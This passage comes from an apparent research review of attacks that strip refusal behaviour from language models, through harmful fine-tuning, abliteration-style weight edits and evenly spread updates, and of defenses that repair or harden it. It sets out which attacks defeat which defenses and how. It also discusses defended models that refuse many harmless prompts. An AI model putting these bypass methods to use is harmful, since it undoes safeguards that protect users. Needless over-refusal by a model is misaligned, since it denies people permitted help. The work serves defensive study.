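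Knowing about the repair did not guarantee that an attacker could defeat it. Another attack suppressed the strongest directions throughout training. It removed refusals in only two runs, and in both the repair brought them back to between 72% and 94%.

A provider could reject evenly spread updates because they stand out from harmless ones. On a scale where 1 is perfectly even, such an update scored 0.97, and the attacker could not bring the score below 0.80, while the highest of 75 harmless fine-tunes scored 0.55. But the same measure, set to allow about 5% false alarms, caught only 3 of the 14 attacks that the repair failed to undo. Ten of the 11 it missed were ordinary attacks with longer or wider training. Running harmful test requests through the repaired model is a better check. It would have exposed all 14 attacks, though it can miss a model whose refusals fail only when the prompt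 contains a hidden trigger.

Some weight repairs did work against the evenly spread attack. Lee and colleagues also tried one modeled on Safe LoRA, which uses the difference between a chat model and its base version to decide which parts of an update to keep. It restored refusal to between 94% and 98%. Shrinking the update to the same size, 8% of the original, restored refusal to the same range. A model that keeps 8% of its fine-tuning is almost the released model again, so the result is much less impressive than it sounds. The attacker also had not prepared for the Safe LoRA repair.

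### Where refusal can be recovered and where it can be defended

A provider that controls the training run might prefer to prevent the damage by freezing the layers that matter for refusal. To find them, Lee and colleagues copied the released model's state after one layer into the damaged model, as in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, but repeated the copy for every new token. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying at the early layers changed nothing, while copying at layer 15 of 32 brought the refusal rate back to between 77% and 91%. The damaged model's later layers could therefore still turn an undamaged internal state into a refusal.

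Freezing the layers that this result seems to single out did not stop the attack. Lee and colleagues froze all the layers up to the recovery point in six models from four families (18 of the 32 layers in Llama) and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. The released models had refused more than 90% of requests, but after the attack none refused more than 3%. Li and colleagues had proposed a defense of this kind in 2025, freezing a band of middle layers, and had tested it on ordinary and backdoor data. Freezing their bands in the four models they had studied left refusal rates between 0% and 19%.

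In a repeat of the copying test on the Llama with frozen layers, the recovery point had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, because the attack had damaged the layers that were not frozen.

Recovering a refusal by copying does not show that freezing the layers below the recovery point would protect the model. A refusal depends on every layer between the prompt and the output, so training can break it at many points. Let h be the released model's state at the recovery point and U the layers above it after the first attack. The copying test shows that U turns h into a refusal. For freezing to protect the model, every U′ that an attacker could produce by training those upper layers must also turn h into a refusal, and the test covers only U.

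The same result shows a weakness in Yang and colleagues' repair, which compares the two models at a layer two thirds of the way up and resets nothing above it. When only the last four layers were trained, the attack still cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusals to 1% or less. Such an attack does not change the state that the repair compares, so the repair would detect no mismatch and reset nothing. Nobody has tested this, but it follows from the method.

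Freezing did reduce unsafe answers in all six models, as judged by Llama Guard 3. In OLMo 2 13B, the rate fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. Many of the answers restated the request and then called it illegal, which gives no help but doesn't count as a refusal. Freezing also preserved refusals when there was little harmful data. With five harmful examples, the frozen Llama still refused 91% to 96% of requests, and with five among 95 harmless ones it refused 74% to 92% and learned the customer's task. With 15 harmful examples in a hundred, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing is therefore a reasonable precaution for customers whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples.

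The experiments also show that probes provide only weak evidence that fine-tuning leaves refusal mechanisms intact. Lee and colleagues found, as others had, that probes can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones in damaged models. But they also trained probes on three base models with no safety training, and those probes ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 95% to 98% for the chat versions. Most of what the probes detect therefore comes from pretraining and could survive even if nothing from safety training did.

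From these failures they derive five checks for any defense that relies on having located a behavior:

- Tell the attacker how the defense works.
- Report the range of attack strengths over which it holds.
- Test it on harmless requests.
- Compare it with a control that changes the model by as much but ignores the location.
- Give the defender something to measure that warns of failure.

The third check comes from an attempt to restore refusals by adding the refusal direction back into the model's internal state as it ran. The best version reached only 37% refusal on Llama. It reached 98% on Qwen, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts.

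### Writing the refusal direction into the weights

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, try to avoid this by changing the weights in a way that should act mainly on harmful requests. Their method, SPECTRA, takes the refusal direction r from the original model and changes the matrices that write to the residual stream in one layer of the fine-tuned model:

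W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Here α sets the strength, and Π is a projection that keeps the output directions the matrix uses most when the model processes harmful prompts. If the old matrix outputs h, the new one outputs h + α(rᵀΠh)r, so the push towards refusal grows with the component of Πh along r. In practice Π is a coarse filter, because it keeps between half and three quarters of all directions for the Llama models.

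Without Π, the formula is weight orthogonalization with the sign reversed. In the earlier two-dimensional example, r was (0.6, 0.8) and the matrix's output was (1, 2), which has a component of 2.2 along r. Setting α to 0.5 adds 1.1 times r to the output, giving (1.66, 2.88) and raising the component along r to 3.3.

This means that SPECTRA amplifies whatever the matrix already writes along r and can't create it. If someone has removed r completely by a weight edit, rᵀW is zero, there is nothing to amplify, and the repair changes nothing. An attacker can also undo it exactly. For r of length one,

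(I − rrᵀ)W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

so applying the usual edit to the repaired matrix gives the same result as applying it to the unrepaired one. SFT does better on both counts. It restored many of the refusals in Glass and colleagues' edited models, by a route that hardly used the missing direction.

Chhabra and colleagues tested SPECTRA on five models that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. None had undergone harmful training, and three, all based on Llama-2-7B-Chat, still refused plain AdvBench requests before the repair. Only a finance version of Gemma-2-9B was seriously damaged. SPECTRA reduced its attack success rate from 21% to 0% on AdvBench and from 71.8% to 7.0% on harmful financial requests.

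For the other models, the main benefit was resistance to jailbreaks. One attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply, and Chhabra and colleagues ran this search directly on the repaired models. GCG's attack success rate fell from 66% to 1% on the finance version of Gemma. It fell less on Llama, from 66% to 43% on the law version and from 62% to 47% on the finance version.

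The finance Gemma also lost the most ability, falling from 91.0 to 86.0 on BoolQ, a reading test. False refusals on 1,000 Alpaca instructions, few of which sound dangerous, rose by at most 1.3 points.

### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

The table compares these repairs with the single-refusal SFT from *Safety at One Shot*. The figures come from different models and attacks, so they allow order-of-magnitude comparisons at best.

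| Repair | Needs, besides the damaged model | Cost in ability | Attackers who knew the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on one refusal | One example | Task score down 0.2 points at most | Several, none successful on Llama |
| Removing two directions, Lee and colleagues | Original weights | Depends on the measure | One succeeded, one mostly failed |
| Refusal direction, Chhabra and colleagues | Original weights, harmful and harmless prompts | Up to 5 points on one general test | Jailbreak prompts only |
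| Resetting weights, Yang and colleagues | Original weights, 256 harmful prompts | Task performance down 2.9% | None |
| Deleting weights, Huang and colleagues | 2,000 harmful examples | Task accuracy down 1.8 points | None |
| Transplanting neurons, Yi and colleagues | A strengthened copy of the original | No loss on average | None |

How much removing directions hurts performance on the customer's task depends on how one measures that performance. Lee and colleagues mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data, then removed only as many directions as the repair required. The model kept 98% of its gain in the probability it gave to correct answers. When they compared the text it wrote with those answers, it kept only 28% of its gain, a loss that a provider who checked only the probabilities would miss.

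Avoiding the compute needed for training is a weak reason to use these methods when fine-tuning can repair a model in about 0.02 GPU-hours. Deleting weights takes Huang and colleagues 0.04 hours, and SPECTRA needs its strength and projection tuned separately for each model. Saving compute is the usual argument for these methods, and it made sense when the alternative was another round of preference training on thousands of examples.

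Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning on refusals lowered the rate of harmful answers less than their own method did. That conflicts with *Safety at One Shot*, but the choice of refusals made a large difference in that study too.

Most weight repairs have the advantage of needing no example refusals and no guess about what the attacker's prompts looked like. But each relies on the damage having a particular structure, and an attacker who knows that structure can train the model in a way that avoids it. SFT doesn't use the structure of the update, so spreading the damage evenly shouldn't defeat it. Applying ten small updates on one refusal to the three Llama models with evenly spread damage would test this in a few minutes.

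## Training refusals to withstand a repeated attack

None of these repairs stops someone from attacking the model again, and in the five-round experiment on Llama every new round of harmful training worked. Several research groups have tried to make trained refusals harder to remove, but they used models that had not been unaligned. Their results can therefore only suggest how well an unaligned model repaired with these methods would withstand another attack.

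### Longer refusals against weight edits

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that models rely on a single direction to refuse because their refusals are worded so similarly. Llama-2-7B-Chat refuses requests about phishing, shoplifting and stolen cryptocurrency in nearly the same words, and a model that always writes the same sentence may need only one simple internal signal to start it.

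Abu Shairah and colleagues therefore trained models on refusals with three parts: a neutral description of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. When asked how to forge the sender of an email, for instance, the model defines email spoofing, declines to explain the techniques and mentions fraud and identity theft. GPT-4o wrote such replies to 4,289 harmful prompts. The researchers mixed these with 5,711 ordinary instruction examples and used plain SFT to train three chat models on the mixture.

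They then attacked each hardened model with a new refusal direction computed from that model's internal states. They tried every candidate direction and kept the edit that lowered refusals most while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent. The table shows the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each model refused, as judged by Qwen2.5-14B.

| Model | Released | Released, then edited | Hardened | Hardened, then edited |
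|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

The judge only sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so garbled text would count as a refusal. After the edit, 89.1% of the hardened Llama's answers were coherent. Even if every incoherent answer had counted as a refusal, about 82% of answers would have been both safe and coherent, four times the rate for the released Llama after its edit. A second judge, Llama Guard 3, rated 89.3% to 94.6% of the hardened models' answers as safe, depending on which of the three models it judged.

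In Abu Shairah and colleagues' tests, hardening lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points and made the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The hardened models' replies may also be longer than users want. The researchers did not test for over-refusal, which is a serious gap because 43% of the training examples are refusals. When an attacker edited the hardened models, Llama and the smaller Qwen still refused, and their MMLU scores fell by about five points each. The larger Qwen's score fell by only half a point.

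It isn't clear that the length of the refusals made the difference. The hardened models also trained on 4,289 more refusals than the released ones, and the study has no model trained on the same number of short refusals.

Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that longer refusals spread the signal over many directions, so removing one leaves the others. To support this, they measured the distance between a model's average internal state on harmful requests and its average state on harmless ones. The edit shrank this distance by 26% to 38% in the released models but only by 10% to 18% in the hardened ones. However, the distance doesn't predict which model will refuse. After the edit, it was 83 in the released Llama, which refused 21% of requests, and 61 in the hardened Llama, which refused 93%.

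A simpler explanation is that refusal arises later in the hardened models. They begin by describing the topic, much as they would for a harmless question, so there may be little sign of a refusal at the end of the prompt, where the attack searches for one. If so, the training has hidden the direction from the usual search without spreading it out. Measuring the direction again just after the neutral description would help distinguish the two explanations.

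### Newer models and newer edits

Other defenses simulate the edit during training. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites one that cut the edit's success on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%, and another that removes the refusal direction at random during fine-tuning so that the model learns to rebuild its refusals. But in earlier work that Young also cites, adversarial safety training moved one 7-billion-parameter model's refusal signal to an earlier layer without spreading it over more directions. An attacker who searched every layer might still find it.

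Attackers have also begun using edits that don't require a refusal direction. One newer method, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), adjusts each chosen weight matrix so that its outputs on harmful requests resemble its outputs on harmless ones. Young points out that defenses designed to make a refusal direction harder to find may no longer help against ARA. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested their longer refusals only against the removal of one direction at a time.

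The developer of ARA reports that the older edits increasingly fail on recent models. If that were true in general, a provider could get some durability by starting from a newer model. Young tested the claim on five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, using the same prompts and search budget for each model. A model counted as harder to edit if it still refused more of 972 harmful prompts after the edit, according to the WildGuard classifier.

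There was no general trend from older to newer models. After edits that remove directions, the newer model in a pair refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than the older one. After ARA, it refused between 26 points less and 34 points more. The only difference that clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs was in OLMo, where the newer release kept more of its refusals after edits that remove directions. Gemma's apparent increase came from one collection of requests for malicious code, and on the public test sets the newer model refused less than the older one.

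A newer model can resist an edit for reasons unrelated to its safety training. In some architectures, for example, a normalization step after each block lets part of the removed direction back into the residual stream, and later layers can partly compensate for an edit. Each search was also limited to 100 trials, so an attacker who ran more might overcome even OLMo's extra resistance.

### Counting the harmful examples needed

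In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of additional safety training on Llama-3.1-8B, including plain SFT on refusals. For each, they resumed harmful training and counted how many harmful examples it took to unalign the model.

Their own method starts from the finding that chat models represent the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it along two different directions. Some jailbreak prompts suppress one of the signals and leave the other active. HARC fine-tunes the model with LoRA so that both become active together. For a harmful request, the main part of the loss is

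L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the model's internal state lines up with each direction, on a scale from −1 to 1, and m is the level that both should reach. If m is 0.5 and a jailbreak leaves p_harm at 0.6 but p_ref at 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal signal. HARC applies the same idea to the model's answers, and adds SFT on refusals and a penalty for changing how the model answers harmless prompts.

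HARC worked well against jailbreak prompts, the threat it was designed for. It lowered the average harm score over four kinds of jailbreak from 0.43 to 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain SFT on the same data lowered the score to 0.16, but the model then refused 23.9% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 3.5% for HARC.

The advantage disappeared under harmful fine-tuning. Within about 160 harmful examples, the HARC model was back at the level of the undefended model, much like the plain SFT model. Circuit breakers, which push the model's internal states at two layers away from their usual values on harmful requests, gave partial protection until about 400 examples. The RepBend model gave no harmful answers throughout the attack, but it had already refused 87.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts before the attack, so its apparent durability has very little value.

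Chua and colleagues say HARC is weak because it changes the model only along a few directions, which leaves an attacker little to undo but also keeps side effects small. The trade-off between durability and side effects can't be strict, because circuit breakers lasted longer than HARC, and the model trained with them refused hardly more harmless XSTest prompts than the released model did (11.3% compared with 10.9%). The test covers one model and one attack method, so the exact counts may not carry over to others.

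Plain SFT on more refusals therefore seems to make the repair only slightly more durable, and an attacker who can find 160 harmful examples can usually find 400. Guo and colleagues also found that extra safety examples did little to protect intact models from later training on harmless instructions.

### A model that breaks when retrained

A defender can try to make harmful training produce a useless model, rather than slow the training down. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method meant to ruin a model's general abilities if someone fine-tunes it on harmful answers.

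Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. A small harmful training step of size η subtracts ηg_a from the weights, which changes the loss on ordinary examples by about

−η ‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖ cos(g_a, g_b)

If the two gradients have lengths 2 and 3, η is 0.01 and the cosine is −0.5, the ordinary loss rises by 0.03. With a cosine of +0.5, it would fall by the same amount. SEAM adds the cosine to its own training loss. This pushes the cosine towards −1, so that every step that teaches harmful answers also damages the model's ordinary ones.

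The loss has two other terms. The first makes harmful answers less likely from the start, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. The second is ordinary SFT on refusals. Without it, the model lost nearly all its ability during hardening.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues hardened Llama-2-7B against some kinds of harm, then attacked it with examples of other kinds at five levels of intensity. They measured harm by a classifier's average score for the answers, and ability by four standard tests. The four strongest attacks raised the ordinary model's harm score to between 77% and 80% and barely reduced its ability. The hardened model's harm score stayed at 1.5% or less under the same four attacks. Its average test score fell from 47.7% to 26.6% as they grew stronger, which is close to guessing on some of the tests.

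The weakest attack did better, raising the hardened model's harm score to 11.7% and leaving its ability at 49.7%. This narrowly met the paper's definition of a compromised model, which is a harm score above 10% with ability above 30%.

The deterrent is also weaker than it sounds for open models. Someone who downloaded the model still has the original file, so they don't need to restore a destroyed copy, which Wang and colleagues report is extremely hard. If an attack fails, they lose one training run and can then try a gentler one.

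### Weight edits on models hardened against training

The trap works only if the attacker follows the harmful gradient, which a weight edit doesn't do. When Kuo and colleagues edited a Llama-3.1-8B that they had hardened with SEAM, its ASR on HarmBench rose from 1% to 93%, compared with 97% for an edited model without the defense. The hardened model also didn't self-destruct, as its MMLU score fell only from 63.0 to 61.5 after one such edit.

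These ASRs are high partly because of how the test counts a success. Each edit changed a single layer, and Kuo and colleagues made 96 of them, varying the layer and the strength. A request counted as a success if any of the 96 edited models answered it. A single edit chosen at random reached an ASR of only 5% on HarmBench. But picking the edits on a separate set of requests made the search much cheaper, and five edits chosen in this way reached 90%. (The test of longer refusals reported one edited model at a time, so its figures would probably look worse if someone scored them in this way.)

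TAR, the other defense in the main comparison, held up better. It simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still tends to refuse afterwards. Under the same edits, its ASR on BeaverTails was 26%, compared with 73% for SEAM. For HarmBench, the paper reports both 33% and 77%. The higher figure must be closer to the truth, because five random edits already reached 52% and a search that includes more edits can't do worse. TAR also lowered the MMLU score the most, to 47.4 from the released model's 68.0. Some of its apparent safety may come from being less able to write a useful harmful answer.

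Kuo and colleagues then tried to defend against the edit. During training, their method computes a refusal direction, removes it, and changes the original weights so that harmful answers become less likely in the edited model. On Gemma-3-1B, this reduced the edit's ASR from 93% to 49%, but the model began refusing 11% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, up from none. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR fell from 99% to 65%.

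The defense did not protect against harmful fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues trained each Llama model for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The ASR was 76.6% without a defense and 76.8% with this one. Combining it with TAR gave the best overall result, but the ASRs were still high, at 43.0% after fine-tuning and 67.0% after an edit.

SEAM also did badly here, with an ASR of 73.4% after the kind of attack it was built to resist. Wang and colleagues had reported a harm score of only 9.5% after fine-tuning on data in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. The two groups used different models and measures, and Kuo and colleagues also trained SEAM on different data and ran their attack for far more passes. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but a defense that depends so heavily on such details is unreliable.

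### Rehearsing longer attacks

Kuo and colleagues conclude that open models will stay exploitable as long as defenses suppress harmful behavior without removing the knowledge behind it. A month later, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) was more optimistic, at least about resistance to fine-tuning. It argues that earlier defenses were weak because they trained against simulated attacks that were too short. TAR simulates a new attack for every update of the defended model, so using long attacks takes a great deal of compute. The paper's new method, PATCHER, simulates one attack of 300 steps and reuses it for the next 1,000 updates.

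The reuse is possible because PATCHER treats an attack as a fixed change δ to the weights. Its loss is the ordinary SFT loss on safe answers to harmful prompts, computed at two sets of weights:

L(θ) = α L_SFT(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L_SFT(θ)

The first term is low only if the model would still answer safely after the attack, and the second is low only if it answers safely now. The two terms count equally in the main experiments. After 1,000 updates, PATCHER simulates another attack on the new weights, and it repeats this cycle 15 times. Training this way takes a little over twice as long as plain SFT.

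A theorem supports the emphasis on longer rehearsals. Let σ be the relative error in the gradient that the defender uses, compared with the gradient that would best protect the model against the real attack. If the real attack has T_test steps and the rehearsal T_train, then for small step sizes η

σ ≤ η (M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train)) + terms of order η²

where M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the harmful and safe losses and G limits the ratio of their gradients. Lengthening the rehearsal shrinks the second part of the bound, which disappears when the two lengths match. The first part remains, however, and grows with the length of the real attack, so the theorem doesn't promise protection against a patient attacker. The experiments also fit it only partly. Robustness improved quickly as the rehearsal grew from 50 to 300 steps but levelled off beyond that, although the test attack ran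 for 2,000. The paper suggests that the rehearsed attack and the real one drift apart because they use different data.

The experiments started with base models that could follow instructions but had no safety training, so all their refusals came from the added training. The attack used 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful, and updated every weight. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI after the attack, as judged by Qwen3-Max.

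| Model | Plain SFT | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.6 | 93.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.2 | 94.0 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 76.2 | 55.5 |

PATCHER did best on all three models, but its ASR on the largest was still 55.5%, high enough to be useful to an attacker. The results also depended on the harmful data used in the attack. With examples from a different collection, the smallest model had an ASR of 57.3% with PATCHER and 71.1% with plain SFT.

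How much PATCHER improves on plain SFT depends heavily on the judge. With Qwen3-Max as the judge, the smallest model's average ASR over three test sets is 51% after plain SFT and 21% after PATCHER, a difference of 30 points. With four other judges the difference is only 3 to 6 points, because they rate far fewer of the SFT model's answers as harmful. PATCHER has the lower ASR with every judge, but several of these differences are about as large as the variation between its runs.

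In a hand check of 650 answers, Qwen3-Max's labels matched a human labeler's reasonably well. But Qwen3-Max had flagged only 21% of those answers, which is its usual rate for PATCHER and far below its rate for plain SFT. The sample may therefore contain few answers from the SFT model, on which the judges disagree most.

Attackers who changed their training method did better against PATCHER. A higher learning rate raised PATCHER's average ASR to 64.4%, compared with 79.9% for plain SFT. When the attacker trained on preference pairs before the harmful examples, PATCHER lost nearly all its advantage, with an ASR of 42% to 45% in two versions of the attack, compared with 41% to 47% for plain SFT. The paper proposes rehearsing several kinds of attack at once, which might help, but the defender would still have to guess what the next attacker will try.

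### Why the two papers disagree about TAR

Both papers tested TAR, with opposite results. Kuo and colleagues found it the strongest of the five existing defenses in their fine-tuning test, with an ASR of 50.4% compared with 76.6% for the undefended Llama. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, it did much worse than plain SFT on both Qwen models.

The starting models probably explain much of this. Kuo and colleagues applied TAR to chat models that already refused, so it only had to preserve refusals. On the Qwen base models it also had to teach them, with only 250 updates of the defended weights, compared with 15,000 for plain SFT. Each TAR update includes a simulated attack, so the researchers used fewer updates to keep the training budgets comparable. On Llama-3-8B they ran out of memory, so they used the model released by TAR's developers,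 and it beat plain SFT.

That makes the poor TAR scores weak evidence against TAR when used as its developers intended. But a provider who wants to restore refusals starts with a model that has few left, so the provider would have to repair the model before applying a method that only protects existing refusals.

The papers' broader conclusions are compatible. The PATCHER paper tests its defense against fine-tuning and jailbreak prompts but not weight edits, and Kuo and colleagues did not test PATCHER. Their results for other fine-tuning defenses give little reason to expect PATCHER to survive a weight edit. The PATCHER code is public, so this would be easy to test by editing the weights of a model trained with it.

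### Hardening a repair

One experiment with PATCHER comes close to testing a repair. The attacker trained the smallest model for 400 updates on harmful examples and then 1,600 on school mathematics. The average ASR ended at 21.9% for PATCHER and 30.2% for plain SFT. When the mathematics came first, the figures were 30.8% and 44.5%. The researchers interpret the difference between the two orders as a partial recovery of safety during the harmless training, which would fit the earlier signs that harmless data can bring some refusals back. However, they report the ASR only at the end of each sequence, so the size of the recovery is unknown, and they did not attack the model again afterwards.

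Longer refusals would be the easiest of these methods to use in a repair, because a provider would only have to rewrite the examples used for SFT. But the small repairs in *Safety at One Shot* seem to work by reconnecting an old refusal mechanism, so ten updates on a long refusal might just bring back the model's old short refusals, along with the refusal direction that an attacker knows how to find. Abu Shairah and colleagues used 10,000 examples to teach a different way of refusing, and a durable repair may need something closer to that.

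Training on long refusals is most worth trying with weight-edited models, since the refusals that returned in Glass and colleagues' models already worked without the removed direction. Someone could repair two copies of an edited Llama, one with short refusals and one with the same number of long ones, then compute a new refusal direction for each copy and edit both again. If the copy trained on long refusals kept more of its refusals, the longer replies would be worth using, provided that it hadn't also started refusing harmless requests.
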